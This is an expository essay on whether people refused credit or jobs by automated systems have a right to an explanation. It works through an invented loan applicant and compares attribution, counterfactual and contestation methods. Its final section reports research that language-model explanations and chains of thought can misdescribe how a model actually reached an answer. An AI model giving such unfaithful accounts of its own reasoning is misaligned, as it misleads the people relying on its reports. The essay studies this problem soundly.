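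Vredenburgh is more hopeful about simplified models if their results match the original model's on new cases, but she acknowledges that they can create an illusion of understanding. Her position comes close to Babic and Cohen's where the stakes are highest, since she would sometimes prohibit the opaque model altogether. Giving up opaque models may reduce accuracy less than people fear. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

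People may not be able to understand even a faithful explanation. Huang and Grote discuss an argument by Grote and Paulo (2025) that laypeople can't be expected to have the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions establish that models are safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote answer that counterfactual explanations are fairly intuitive, because children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have happened. They also object that relying on institutions alone leaves out the individual's agency. Ana's case adds a practical objection, since an institution that tests the scorecard doesn't know, as she does, that she has paid her bills on time.

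An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, a problem that better software would not solve. An employer looking for an original designer, for example, may not be able to list in advance what would impress her. If she had to follow a list that applicants could check, she might choose worse designers. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust can justify detailed explanations in some settings. Their objection does not apply to Ana's lender, which fixed its criteria before she applied.

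### Denying the right

The most direct argument against such a right is Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025). They consider a right to reasons for a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

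How rare such cases are is partly an empirical question. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in December 2012, about one consumer in twenty had a credit report error whose correction moved them into a better risk category. That share is not negligible. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that a copy of the file would expose the error without an explanation. This is true in Ana's case, but she needs a reason to request the file and some idea of which entry to check, and a short explanation gives her both.

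Other critics hold that a reliable system is enough. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands, and that patients suffer if doctors choose an explainable diagnostic tool over a more accurate one. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give paracetamol as an example of a trusted drug whose workings nobody fully understands. They would trust an opaque model if it is reliable and someone can morally justify how it distributes benefits and harms.

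Even a reliable system can be wrong about Ana, however. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people need to understand why a decision is correct more than they need to understand how the algorithm works. Ana's lender could not justify refusing her, because its case rests on a false entry.

Buijsman challenges the reliability argument by pointing out that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions if people make the final choice. In one experiment, participants working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive 55.5 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the output of a system that was 86 per cent accurate were correct 53.9 per cent of the time, largely because they stuck to their own answers. Buijsman concedes that current explanations often fail to solve this problem. He concludes that opaque software may support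 human decision-makers only if they can explain the final decision without referring to the software.

### Double standards for people and machines

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. A loan officer can always give a reason, but it may not be the real reason for her decision. If society accepts her explanation anyway, it seems unfair to require an accurate one from software.

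Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In a well-known example from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had played a part. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had participants choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

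The stockings study has a less damaging interpretation. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that people who looked from left to right may have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. They could then truthfully deny choosing a pair for its position. Judging stockings or faces is also very different from deciding about a loan. Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) studied a more similar decision, asking participants to assess applicants for police chief. Participants tended to treat whatever qualifications a male applicant had as the ones the job required. The bias disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

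That result suggests raising the standard for people, by having them state their rules in advance, but gives little support for lowering it for machines. It also fits Vredenburgh's view, because the right she defends applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as software. Jongepier and Keymolen likewise reject any special rule for machines.

A stated reason can be useful even if it was not the real motive. Babic and colleagues point out that an American appeals court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating the judge's actual motive. Similarly, if a loan officer cites a missed payment, Ana can disprove it even if he had a different motive. This protects her only if the lender must reconsider once its stated reason proves false, because otherwise it can find another reason.

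Software may also warrant a stricter standard than people do. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she deals with. Lazar contrasts such limited influence with that of the chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. An instruction to the company's engineers about what counts as fair could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Vredenburgh argues that explanations can also be easier to produce for software, because developers already have tools that identify the criteria behind a result.

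Zerilli and his colleagues want software to provide the kind of reasons people give each other, and oppose demands for a description of its inner workings. Ana could accept that limit, since "you missed a payment ten months ago" is an ordinary human reason. Whether only a person can properly give reasons is a separate question.

### What Ana's lender would have to provide

The arguments lead to different duties, and not all of them would bring the false entry to light.

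| Argument | What the lender would owe | Would Ana discover the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The general rules, the reasons for them and a free adviser | Probably, by comparing the rules with her own history |
| Lazar | An account of the whole system that citizens can assess | Only if she also sees the evidence against her |
| Grant, Behrends and Basl | Proper consideration of her case | Perhaps not, but the lender might find it |
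| Dishaw | The reasons for refusing her in particular | Yes, if they include the missed payment |
| Taylor; Grote and Paulo | Good outcomes, or independent proof that the system is safe | No |

Proof that the scorecard is reliable is still valuable to Ana. An accurate account of her 390 points would not show her that the scorecard was bad, and she has neither the data nor the training to test it. An applicant therefore has reason to want experts to check the scorecard's reliability and to be told the facts of her own case.

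Vredenburgh would allow AI systems to answer applicants' questions where the stakes of any one decision are fairly low, and save human advisers for people who need help with an appeal. She regards the right to an explanation as one of several rights that depend on each other, because applicants who get an explanation still need an appeals process to overturn a refusal, and that process is no use to people who can't tell whether to appeal.

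## How software produces reasons for a decision

A lender that refuses thousands of applicants usually has software produce the reasons as well as the decisions. Researchers designed most methods of generating reasons with far more complicated models than Ana's scorecard in mind. But the scorecard is a good example of how the methods work, because anyone can check the results by hand and most of the methods' weaknesses appear there too.

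### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution has to compare Ana with another applicant, because her income can only be said to have lowered her score relative to some other income. A common choice is the average applicant. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 45,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 25 per cent and last missed a payment 40 months ago. That person scores 485, 95 points more than Ana.

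Her scorecard is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such models, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives a simple formula:

contribution of an input = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

| | Weight | Ana's file | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 40 | 45 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | −3 | 30 | 25 | −15 |
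| Months since last missed payment | 2 | 10 | 40 | −60 |
| **Total** | | | | **−95** |

The contributions add up to the whole gap between 485 and 390, and the missed payment accounts for almost two thirds of it. The lender gave Ana 20 points for her payment history, which is 60 fewer than the average. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with the average would make her suspicious.

The formula is a special case of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. SHAP, a popular software tool, applies the idea to models. The calculation starts from the average applicant, switches the inputs to Ana's values one at a time and records how far the score moves at each step. It does this for every possible order and takes the average:

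contribution of input j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs switched before j, and v is the expected score after those switches. Ana's three inputs can be switched in six orders, which all give the same result because a thousand euros of income is worth four points whatever her debts are.

The order matters when inputs interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units to her risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3 units, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method credits each of the two interacting factors with 2 units, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either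 the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that dependence between inputs can by itself make attribution methods disagree, even about an input that enters the model linearly. Suppose that applicants who earn 40,000 euros have an average debt ratio of 26 per cent, and that those with a ratio of 30 per cent earn 41,000 euros on average. Some methods take account of what one input suggests about another. If such a method starts with Ana's income, her expected score falls by 23 points instead of 20, because a lower income also suggests a higher debt ratio. If it starts with her debt ratio, her income then lowers the score by only 4 points,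 because the ratio already suggested that she earned less than average. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes −13.5 points and debt −21.5, so debt now counts for more than income, although the scorecard and Ana's file are unchanged.

### Imitating the model near one applicant

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced another widely used method, LIME, in 2016. The software invents many applicants who differ a little from Ana and runs the lender's model f on each of them. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results, giving more weight to the invented applicants who resemble her most. In its basic form, LIME chooses the g that minimises

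sum over invented applicants z of closeness(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

and presents the weights in g as the reasons. If f is complicated, g is only an approximation, and it may be badly wrong about people who are unlike Ana.

Ana's scorecard is already linear, so LIME recovers its weights of 4, −3 and 2. These weights rank income first and payment history last, whereas the Shapley values rank payment history far ahead. Both rankings are valid because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how much another thousand euros of income or another month would change Ana's score, and the Shapley values measure how much her differences from the average changed it. LIME's ranking also depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in euros rather than thousands of euros, its weight would be 0.004, so practitioners usually rescale the inputs first.

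### From contributions to reason codes

American lenders turn such figures into reason codes, short standard phrases for the refusal notice. Regulation B's commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with people who only just passed or with the average of all applicants. The table shows the second calculation for Ana's scorecard.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for complex models and that the bank later tried to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between her score and an approved reference profile's score among those factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons. The researchers illustrated it with a reference applicant who was better than three quarters of people on every input. Shanklin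 and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the lender did not approve her, and she could have passed without being an outstanding customer.

The choice of reference applicants can change the main reason given for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a complex model on simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with people who had only just passed. When they limited the comparison to the passing applicants the model treated as most similar to the refused one, the main reason changed for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since replacing it with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed the main reason for only about 7 per cent.

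In one case, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment. That was the main reason for her refusal when she was compared with the broader group, but when she was compared with people who had also paid late, the main reason was her use of credit. This case was chosen because the change was so large.

The same could happen to Ana. Suppose the lender compares her with approved applicants who missed a payment 12 months ago. They earn 46,000 euros on average, have the same debt ratio as Ana, and score 418, 28 points more than she does. Income accounts for 24 of those points and the missed payment for 4, so the notice would give her income as the main reason. Comparing her with people in a similar situation would seem fair if the lender had not used the false entry to decide what her situation is.

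### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that does not divide up the score at all. The software searches for an imaginary file x′ that gets a chosen result y′ and is as close as possible to the applicant's real file x. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

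The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the real file. The software increases λ, which sets how much missing the target counts, until the best x′ is close enough to that target.

Ana's target is 400 points. She could reach it with an extra 2,500 euros of income, five more months, or a debt ratio of about 26.7 per cent instead of 30. Euros, months and percentages have no common unit, so which change is smallest depends on the distance d.

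| How the software measures distance | Income | Debt ratio | Months | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers, income in thousands | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | Income |
| Plain numbers, income in euros | 2,500 | 3.3 | 5 | Debt ratio |
| Relative to the spread among applicants | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.25 | Months |

The last row uses the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice. It divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the median. The table assumes deviations of 8,000 euros, 6 percentage points and 20 months. A lender that follows this recommendation would tell Ana about her payment history, but one that uses unscaled numbers would mention her income or her debts, depending on how its database stores salaries.

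Another option is to add up the squares of the changes, which favours many small changes over one large one. If income is measured in thousands of euros, Ana would need about 1,380 euros more income, a debt ratio one percentage point lower and 0.7 of a month longer since the missed payment. Three changes are a lot to put in a letter, and the lender records only whole months.

Wachter and her colleagues got stranger results from a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One strong student had an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With plain squared distances, the software proposed an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the recommended measure, it kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

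They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, because a single one may concern accurate information about something the applicant cannot change. If Ana received all three of hers, she would at least see that her payment history mattered.

### Links between the inputs

Each counterfactual for Ana changes one input and keeps the others fixed, which may be impossible in real life. Suppose her debt ratio is her yearly debt payments of 12,000 euros divided by her income of 40,000. A higher income would then also lower the ratio, so she could reach 400 points with about 1,620 euros more, instead of the 2,500 given in the explanation. Raising her income could also increase her debt payments, for example if she had to buy a car on credit to get to a better-paid job.

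Wachter and colleagues acknowledge treating inputs as independent. They defend this partly on the grounds that a counterfactual can help people check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. That defence is good in Ana's case, since correcting the missed payment would leave her income and debts as they are, but it is poor if the lender presents the counterfactual as advice on getting the next loan.

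Such advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many applicants follow the advice, the lender's data may change, and the line between approval and refusal may move once the lender refits its model. Ana could wait five months as advised and find that the new scorecard requires more.

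### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy was a reason to refuse according to one explanation and a reason to approve according to another.

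The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One test used a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS program had rated as high or low risk. Each method ranked the same seven inputs by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed even more about 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because those records had 20 inputs instead of seven. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

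Some of these disagreements are not real conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported ones arise between methods that compute different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output with the same inputs, then comparing their reference points and measuring their approximation errors, before concluding that they disagree. Ana's LIME and Shapley results show that the argument is sound, but it will not help an applicant whose letter gives one reason without stating which quantity the software computed.

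Even a single method can give different reasons if the model changes. Thackshanaramana compared Shapley-value explanations of models that made the same predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the rankings of the inputs differed substantially, with a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Some disagreement is expected, because two models can approve and refuse the same people while calculating different scores. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but the reason an applicant receives still depends partly on the type of model the lender chose.

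Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the lender may not be able to identify the most faithful explanation by testing. One test removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how much the result changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether they are enough to produce the result.

Ana's refusal shows that these tests measure different things. If the lender replaced her 10 months with the average of 40, she would score 450 and get the loan, so the missed payment made the difference. But an otherwise average applicant with the same missed payment would score 425 and also get the loan, so the missed payment alone was not enough for a refusal. Ana was refused because of her income, her debts and the missed payment together, and no two of them would have been enough.

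### Choosing a convenient explanation

Any short explanation leaves out some facts, and the lender decides which ones. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that this gives the lender a great deal of power over the applicant. Even a lender that wants to help has to guess which facts would be useful to her, or pry further into her life to find out.

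A lender can choose the explanation that suits its own interests. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn of this danger in explanations that advise people how to get a better result. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different statistical analyses until one gives the desired result. They recommend that explanations aim at understanding instead.

Ana's lender would probably rather cite her income. She supplied that figure herself and is unlikely to dispute it, but she might complain about a missed payment she doesn't remember, and staff would have to investigate. Without lying or even looking at her case, the lender could choose a distance measure or a reference group that made the software give income as the reason for most refusals. An outsider might mistake that choice for a technical detail.

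Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can also manipulate the output of LIME and SHAP, for example to make a discriminatory model look fair. The CJEU's requirement that an explanation describe the procedure "actually applied" clearly forbids such manipulation. It is less effective against a lender that selects among true reasons, because each of them is faithful to the model. A regulator would have to examine how the lender selects its reasons, which would be easier if lenders had to record and justify their choice of method, reference group and distance measure.

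Huang and Grote suggest letting the applicant test a limited number of counterfactuals that she chooses herself. Ana could enter 60 months in place of 10 and see the score rise to 490. She would then know that the payment record had determined the outcome, though she would still have to show that the record was wrong.

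## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Learning that another 2,500 euros of income would have got her the loan can help Ana plan her next application. But to have this refusal reversed, she needs evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that the usual explanations can provide that evidence, as do Huang and Grote.

### Planning around a decision and disputing it

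Recourse and contestation can both get an applicant the loan, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that they have to change different things. Recourse has to change both the lender's decision and whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

According to Huang and Grote, philosophers have defended recourse in two ways. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that people can plan their lives only if institutions are regular and understandable enough for them to avoid another refusal. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse should give people real options, so the advice must be feasible and varied enough to suit different lives. Both defences are persuasive when the refusal was correct, but after a mistaken refusal, the advice places the burden of changing on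 someone who did nothing wrong.

Recourse and contestation also require different facts. Advice on recourse has to concern something the applicant can change, so it is no use telling her that she would have succeeded if she were three years younger. But if she suspects discrimination, she needs to ask about her age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

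### Errors near the applicant's case

People often judge an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. Most would expect asking for a larger loan to reduce an applicant's chances. Yet a model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 and would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks like a good reason to reverse the refusal.

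Explanations from three methods can each conflict with a different rule of thumb. Counterfactuals can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. LIME can conflict with the rule that a change for the better should not lower an applicant's estimated chance of repaying. Anchors looks for a short list of conditions, such as a low account balance and a loan term of more than 31 months, under which the model almost always makes the same decision about similar people. An anchor can conflict with a lender's belief that some other fact is enough to justify approval.

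The table shows how much each kind of evidence can establish, from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features warrant a different decision | Incorrect inputs; predictive multiplicity |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a rule of thumb |
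| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model misjudges the probability for someone with similar features | LIME, with a rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the three explanation methods reach the bottom two levels, but their counterexamples show that the methods can fail to reach any higher, even when the rule of thumb is correct.

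One theorem about counterfactuals concerns a refused applicant and a slightly different, imaginary applicant whom the model would approve. If the two should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the theorem does not show which one.

In the counterexample, each applicant has a single feature, a number between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people above 0.5, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that she would have been approved at just above 0.25. This reveals a real error, because the model should not approve people with such a low chance of repaying, but her own refusal was correct.

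As a rule of thumb, a decision is suspect if a tiny change in the applicant's data would have reversed it, but this rule is doubtful near a pass mark. A lender with a pass mark of 400 points refuses an applicant with 399 and approves one with 400, although the two are almost identical. Any threshold creates such pairs, even with a perfect model, so for someone who only just failed, the tiny change is weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

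Explanations can still be useful to Ana, because she knows the facts of her own life, such as whether she missed a payment. The theorems cover only explanations combined with general rules about lending.

### Three cases of failure

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by asking which counterfactual would expose each of three kinds of mistake. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test, and the counterfactual in his case is that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He could not blame the test without this counterfactual, but he would also have to show that his bipolar disorder caused the result and had little bearing on the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

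A counterfactual about race could be enough to show that a decision was wrong, but an applicant may have to test many counterfactuals. Changing only her race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. With ten such features, each with two possible values, she would have 1,023 combinations of changes to check. Huang and Grote add that she should be able to rely on any of these counterfactuals, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got her the interview. They therefore doubt *Explanation Hacking*'s remedy of giving explanations that aim at understanding. An accurate account of the main reason for a rejection could leave out race if race was only a secondary reason.

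In their second case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would be different if he were not vegan. The model has learned a sensible pattern, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that requires him to avoid too much iron. The counterfactual could help him argue that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to see the connection.

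The third case is Aisha, whose bank overestimated her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she could calculate that her actual ratio was already low enough. But the bank's software cannot identify which entry is wrong, so it may well produce a counterfactual about something else. As a simpler solution, Huang and Grote propose that the bank ask applicants to check their records.

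### Wrong facts in the file

An explanation telling Ana to earn 2,500 euros more would hide the false entry even if it accurately described the scorecard's decision, because the scorecard worked correctly on the wrong data.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision based on an incorrect input is epistemically incorrect if the model is correct and would decide differently with the true data. If Ana's scorecard is sound, she therefore only has to prove that the missed payment was not hers.

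A wrong entry does not always change the result. Suppose Ana really had missed a payment, but 14 months ago instead of 10. Correcting the entry would raise her score from 390 to 398, and the lender would still refuse her. She should get her file corrected, but this error would not justify reversing the decision. An applicant can tell whether an error changed the result only if she sees her data and finds out what result the corrected data would produce.

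### Equally good models that disagree

An applicant may have reason to doubt a refusal even if his file is correct. Suppose Ben, another invented applicant, applies to a lender with a complex model. The lender trains ten models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and all ten are equally accurate overall. Four of them approve Ben and six refuse him. Freiesleben and colleagues would estimate a lower bound on the chance of a wrong decision as follows:

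lower bound = the smaller of the two shares = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

Six of the ten models are wrong about Ben if his features warrant approval, and four are wrong if they warrant refusal, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. "Wrong" here means that the model's decision is not the one Ben's features warrant, so the figure does not measure how likely he is to repay.

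The calculation assumes that Ben's data are correct, that the lender's model is a random pick from such models, and that the ten are a random sample chosen without regard to him. It also assumes the lender has no good reason to think its model is better than the others. The estimate tends to be too low when there are few models. For example, if equally good models split evenly over an applicant and the lender trains only two, the two will agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero. The average estimate would then be 0.25, although the true bound is 0.5.

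The figure of 0.4 measures the risk in picking a model at random, before anyone knows which decision that model will make. It is not the probability that Ben's actual refusal was wrong. If his features do warrant refusal, the lender picked one of the six models that classify him correctly. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, also distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether a prediction could have been different, from correctness. Even when ten models agree, their shared prediction can be wrong.

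Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong in Ben's case, because most of the equally good models support the refusal. But his 0.4 should meet the lower standard that Huang and Grote set for starting a review, although it would not by itself justify approving him.

The reviewer's next step depends on why the models disagree. If all ten estimates of Ben's chance of repaying are within a percentage point or two of the threshold, he is a borderline case. If they range from 20 to 80 per cent, the lender knows little about people like him and should look for more information.

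Multiplicity is more serious in some settings than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of software that predicts reoffending, points out that many different models can still agree about most people. It concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes corrections that developers can use to bring models closer together, with some loss of accuracy. Such corrections would make Ben's result depend less on luck, but the models could still agree on a wrong result.

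### Facts that the model cannot use

Suppose the missed payment really was Ana's, but she missed it because she was in hospital. Her scorecard counts the months since the payment and has no input for why she missed it. The refusal could be epistemically correct given her income, debts and payment history, but incorrect once the lender takes her illness into account. Her illness would then be overruling evidence, as Yaojun's thalassaemia could be in his case.

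Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders should consider such evidence because the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947, requires people to base their beliefs on all available evidence. They also prove that a perfect model with additional information makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than one without it.

Real lenders do not have perfect models, and more information can make an imperfect one less certain. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a health model that compares each patient with similar past patients. The more details it takes into account, the fewer similar patients it can find. The theorem is also difficult to apply to appeals because applicants choose what to submit. Ana would mention the hospital but perhaps not a gambling debt. A lender that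 accepted every favourable fact without looking for unfavourable ones could make worse decisions.

The lender also has no formula for how much a stay in hospital should count. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this reverses the usual roles, because the applicant now has to explain why the new fact makes her likely to repay. They expect the two sides to negotiate, which is one reason to want a person to represent the lender.

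Even good evidence cannot prove that Ana would have repaid. Cen and Raghavan therefore propose that people should not have to prove the decision was mistaken. They defend a right to be an exception, under which a decision-maker may harm someone only after taking proper care to rule out that she is an exception to the general rule. The care required depends on the risk of harm. The decision-maker must consider how much the rule accounts for her circumstances and how uncertain its prediction is.

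For example, a defendant denied bail cannot prove that he would have come to court, but he can argue that the judge relied on a very uncertain prediction and ignored his circumstances. Cen and Raghavan cite a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts must consider the individual offender. Their standard could also help Ben, since disagreement among models is a sign of uncertainty. It offers less to people with small claims, because Cen and Raghavan accept that a cursory check is enough when the risk of harm is low.

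### Letting applicants test the model

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used German credit records and a common type of complex model, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person that a lender could choose from. Applicants would depend less on the lender's choice if they could query the model themselves, as Huang and Grote suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues also propose this and call it what-if access.

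Stewart has worked out the details of a right to test the model behind a decision. A person could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and run up to 50 variations of their case through the version of the model that made it. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would not automatically get her the job, but it would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

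Huang and Grote explain that the number of tests has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But applicants may waste their tests. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows her habits but not which of them matter. They therefore adopt Vredenburgh's idea of case workers, who would help people choose what to test, and accept that this would add to the cost.

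Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant once an outside examiner can query the model, because she can test its decisions directly. This is plausible for an expert who can run thousands of tests. But if an applicant can run only 50 tests and her file has several dozen entries, a short explanation would still help her decide where to start. In the case where Ana was in hospital, no number of tests would help her, because the model has no input for that fact.

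### Who weighs the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender that wants to approve people who will repay, and trusts its model to identify them, cannot consistently refuse Ana once it accepts her true data. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, without going to court. But a lender may care more about handling complaints cheaply than about being right in every case. It could admit that Ana's argument is valid and say that it doesn't believe her documents. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

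Huang and Grote do not trust the lender to choose the explanation, but they say less about what happens once the applicant has her evidence. In their account, what counts as compelling evidence depends on the law or established practice. Their case workers would help applicants prepare a challenge but would not decide it. They also set aside cases where a person makes the final decision with a model's help, in which an applicant might have to contest the person's reasoning as well as the model's.

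Even what-if access requires some good faith from the company. Stewart warns that a company could make its model behave well during tests and discriminate in real decisions, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Regulators would have to run their own unannounced tests and punish companies that treat test queries differently. Stewart would also let an independent adjudicator decide the appeal, and would count missing records against the company. Without such an adjudicator, an employee of the lender that refused Ana would be the first person to judge any proof she had that the missed payment was a stranger's.

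## Reasons written by language models, and the risk of ceding judgement to them

Most applicants would understand little of a list of Shapley values, so Ana's lender may prefer to have a language model write her a letter. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is software that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue any text it is given. The letter would read as though a considerate employee had written it, and Ana could ask the software follow-up questions. But she could not easily tell whether the reasons in the letter were the ones that led to her refusal.

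### How a language model comes to write a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next and picks one. When somebody asks the model to explain a decision it has just made, it runs again with the decision and the question as its input, and generates text that fits them. That input does not include the calculations behind the decision, so Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the new text cannot report them. He calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

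SHAP and LIME have their faults, but they run the lender's model and measure how its output changes. A language model's account of itself involves no such measurement. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined an exact calculation with a kind of lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

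Sarkar believes that giving the decision and the reasons in a single reply makes no difference. That is less clear when the reasons come first. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the answer can depend on those steps. Barez and colleagues set conditions for calling the steps faithful. When a model writes that Ana's debts are too high and then refuses her, that step is relevant only if replacing it with its opposite could change the decision. The decision must also depend on the written steps rather than on an unstated factor, and the steps must include everything critical to the decision, though not every detail of the computation. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, but they are less strict about this because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

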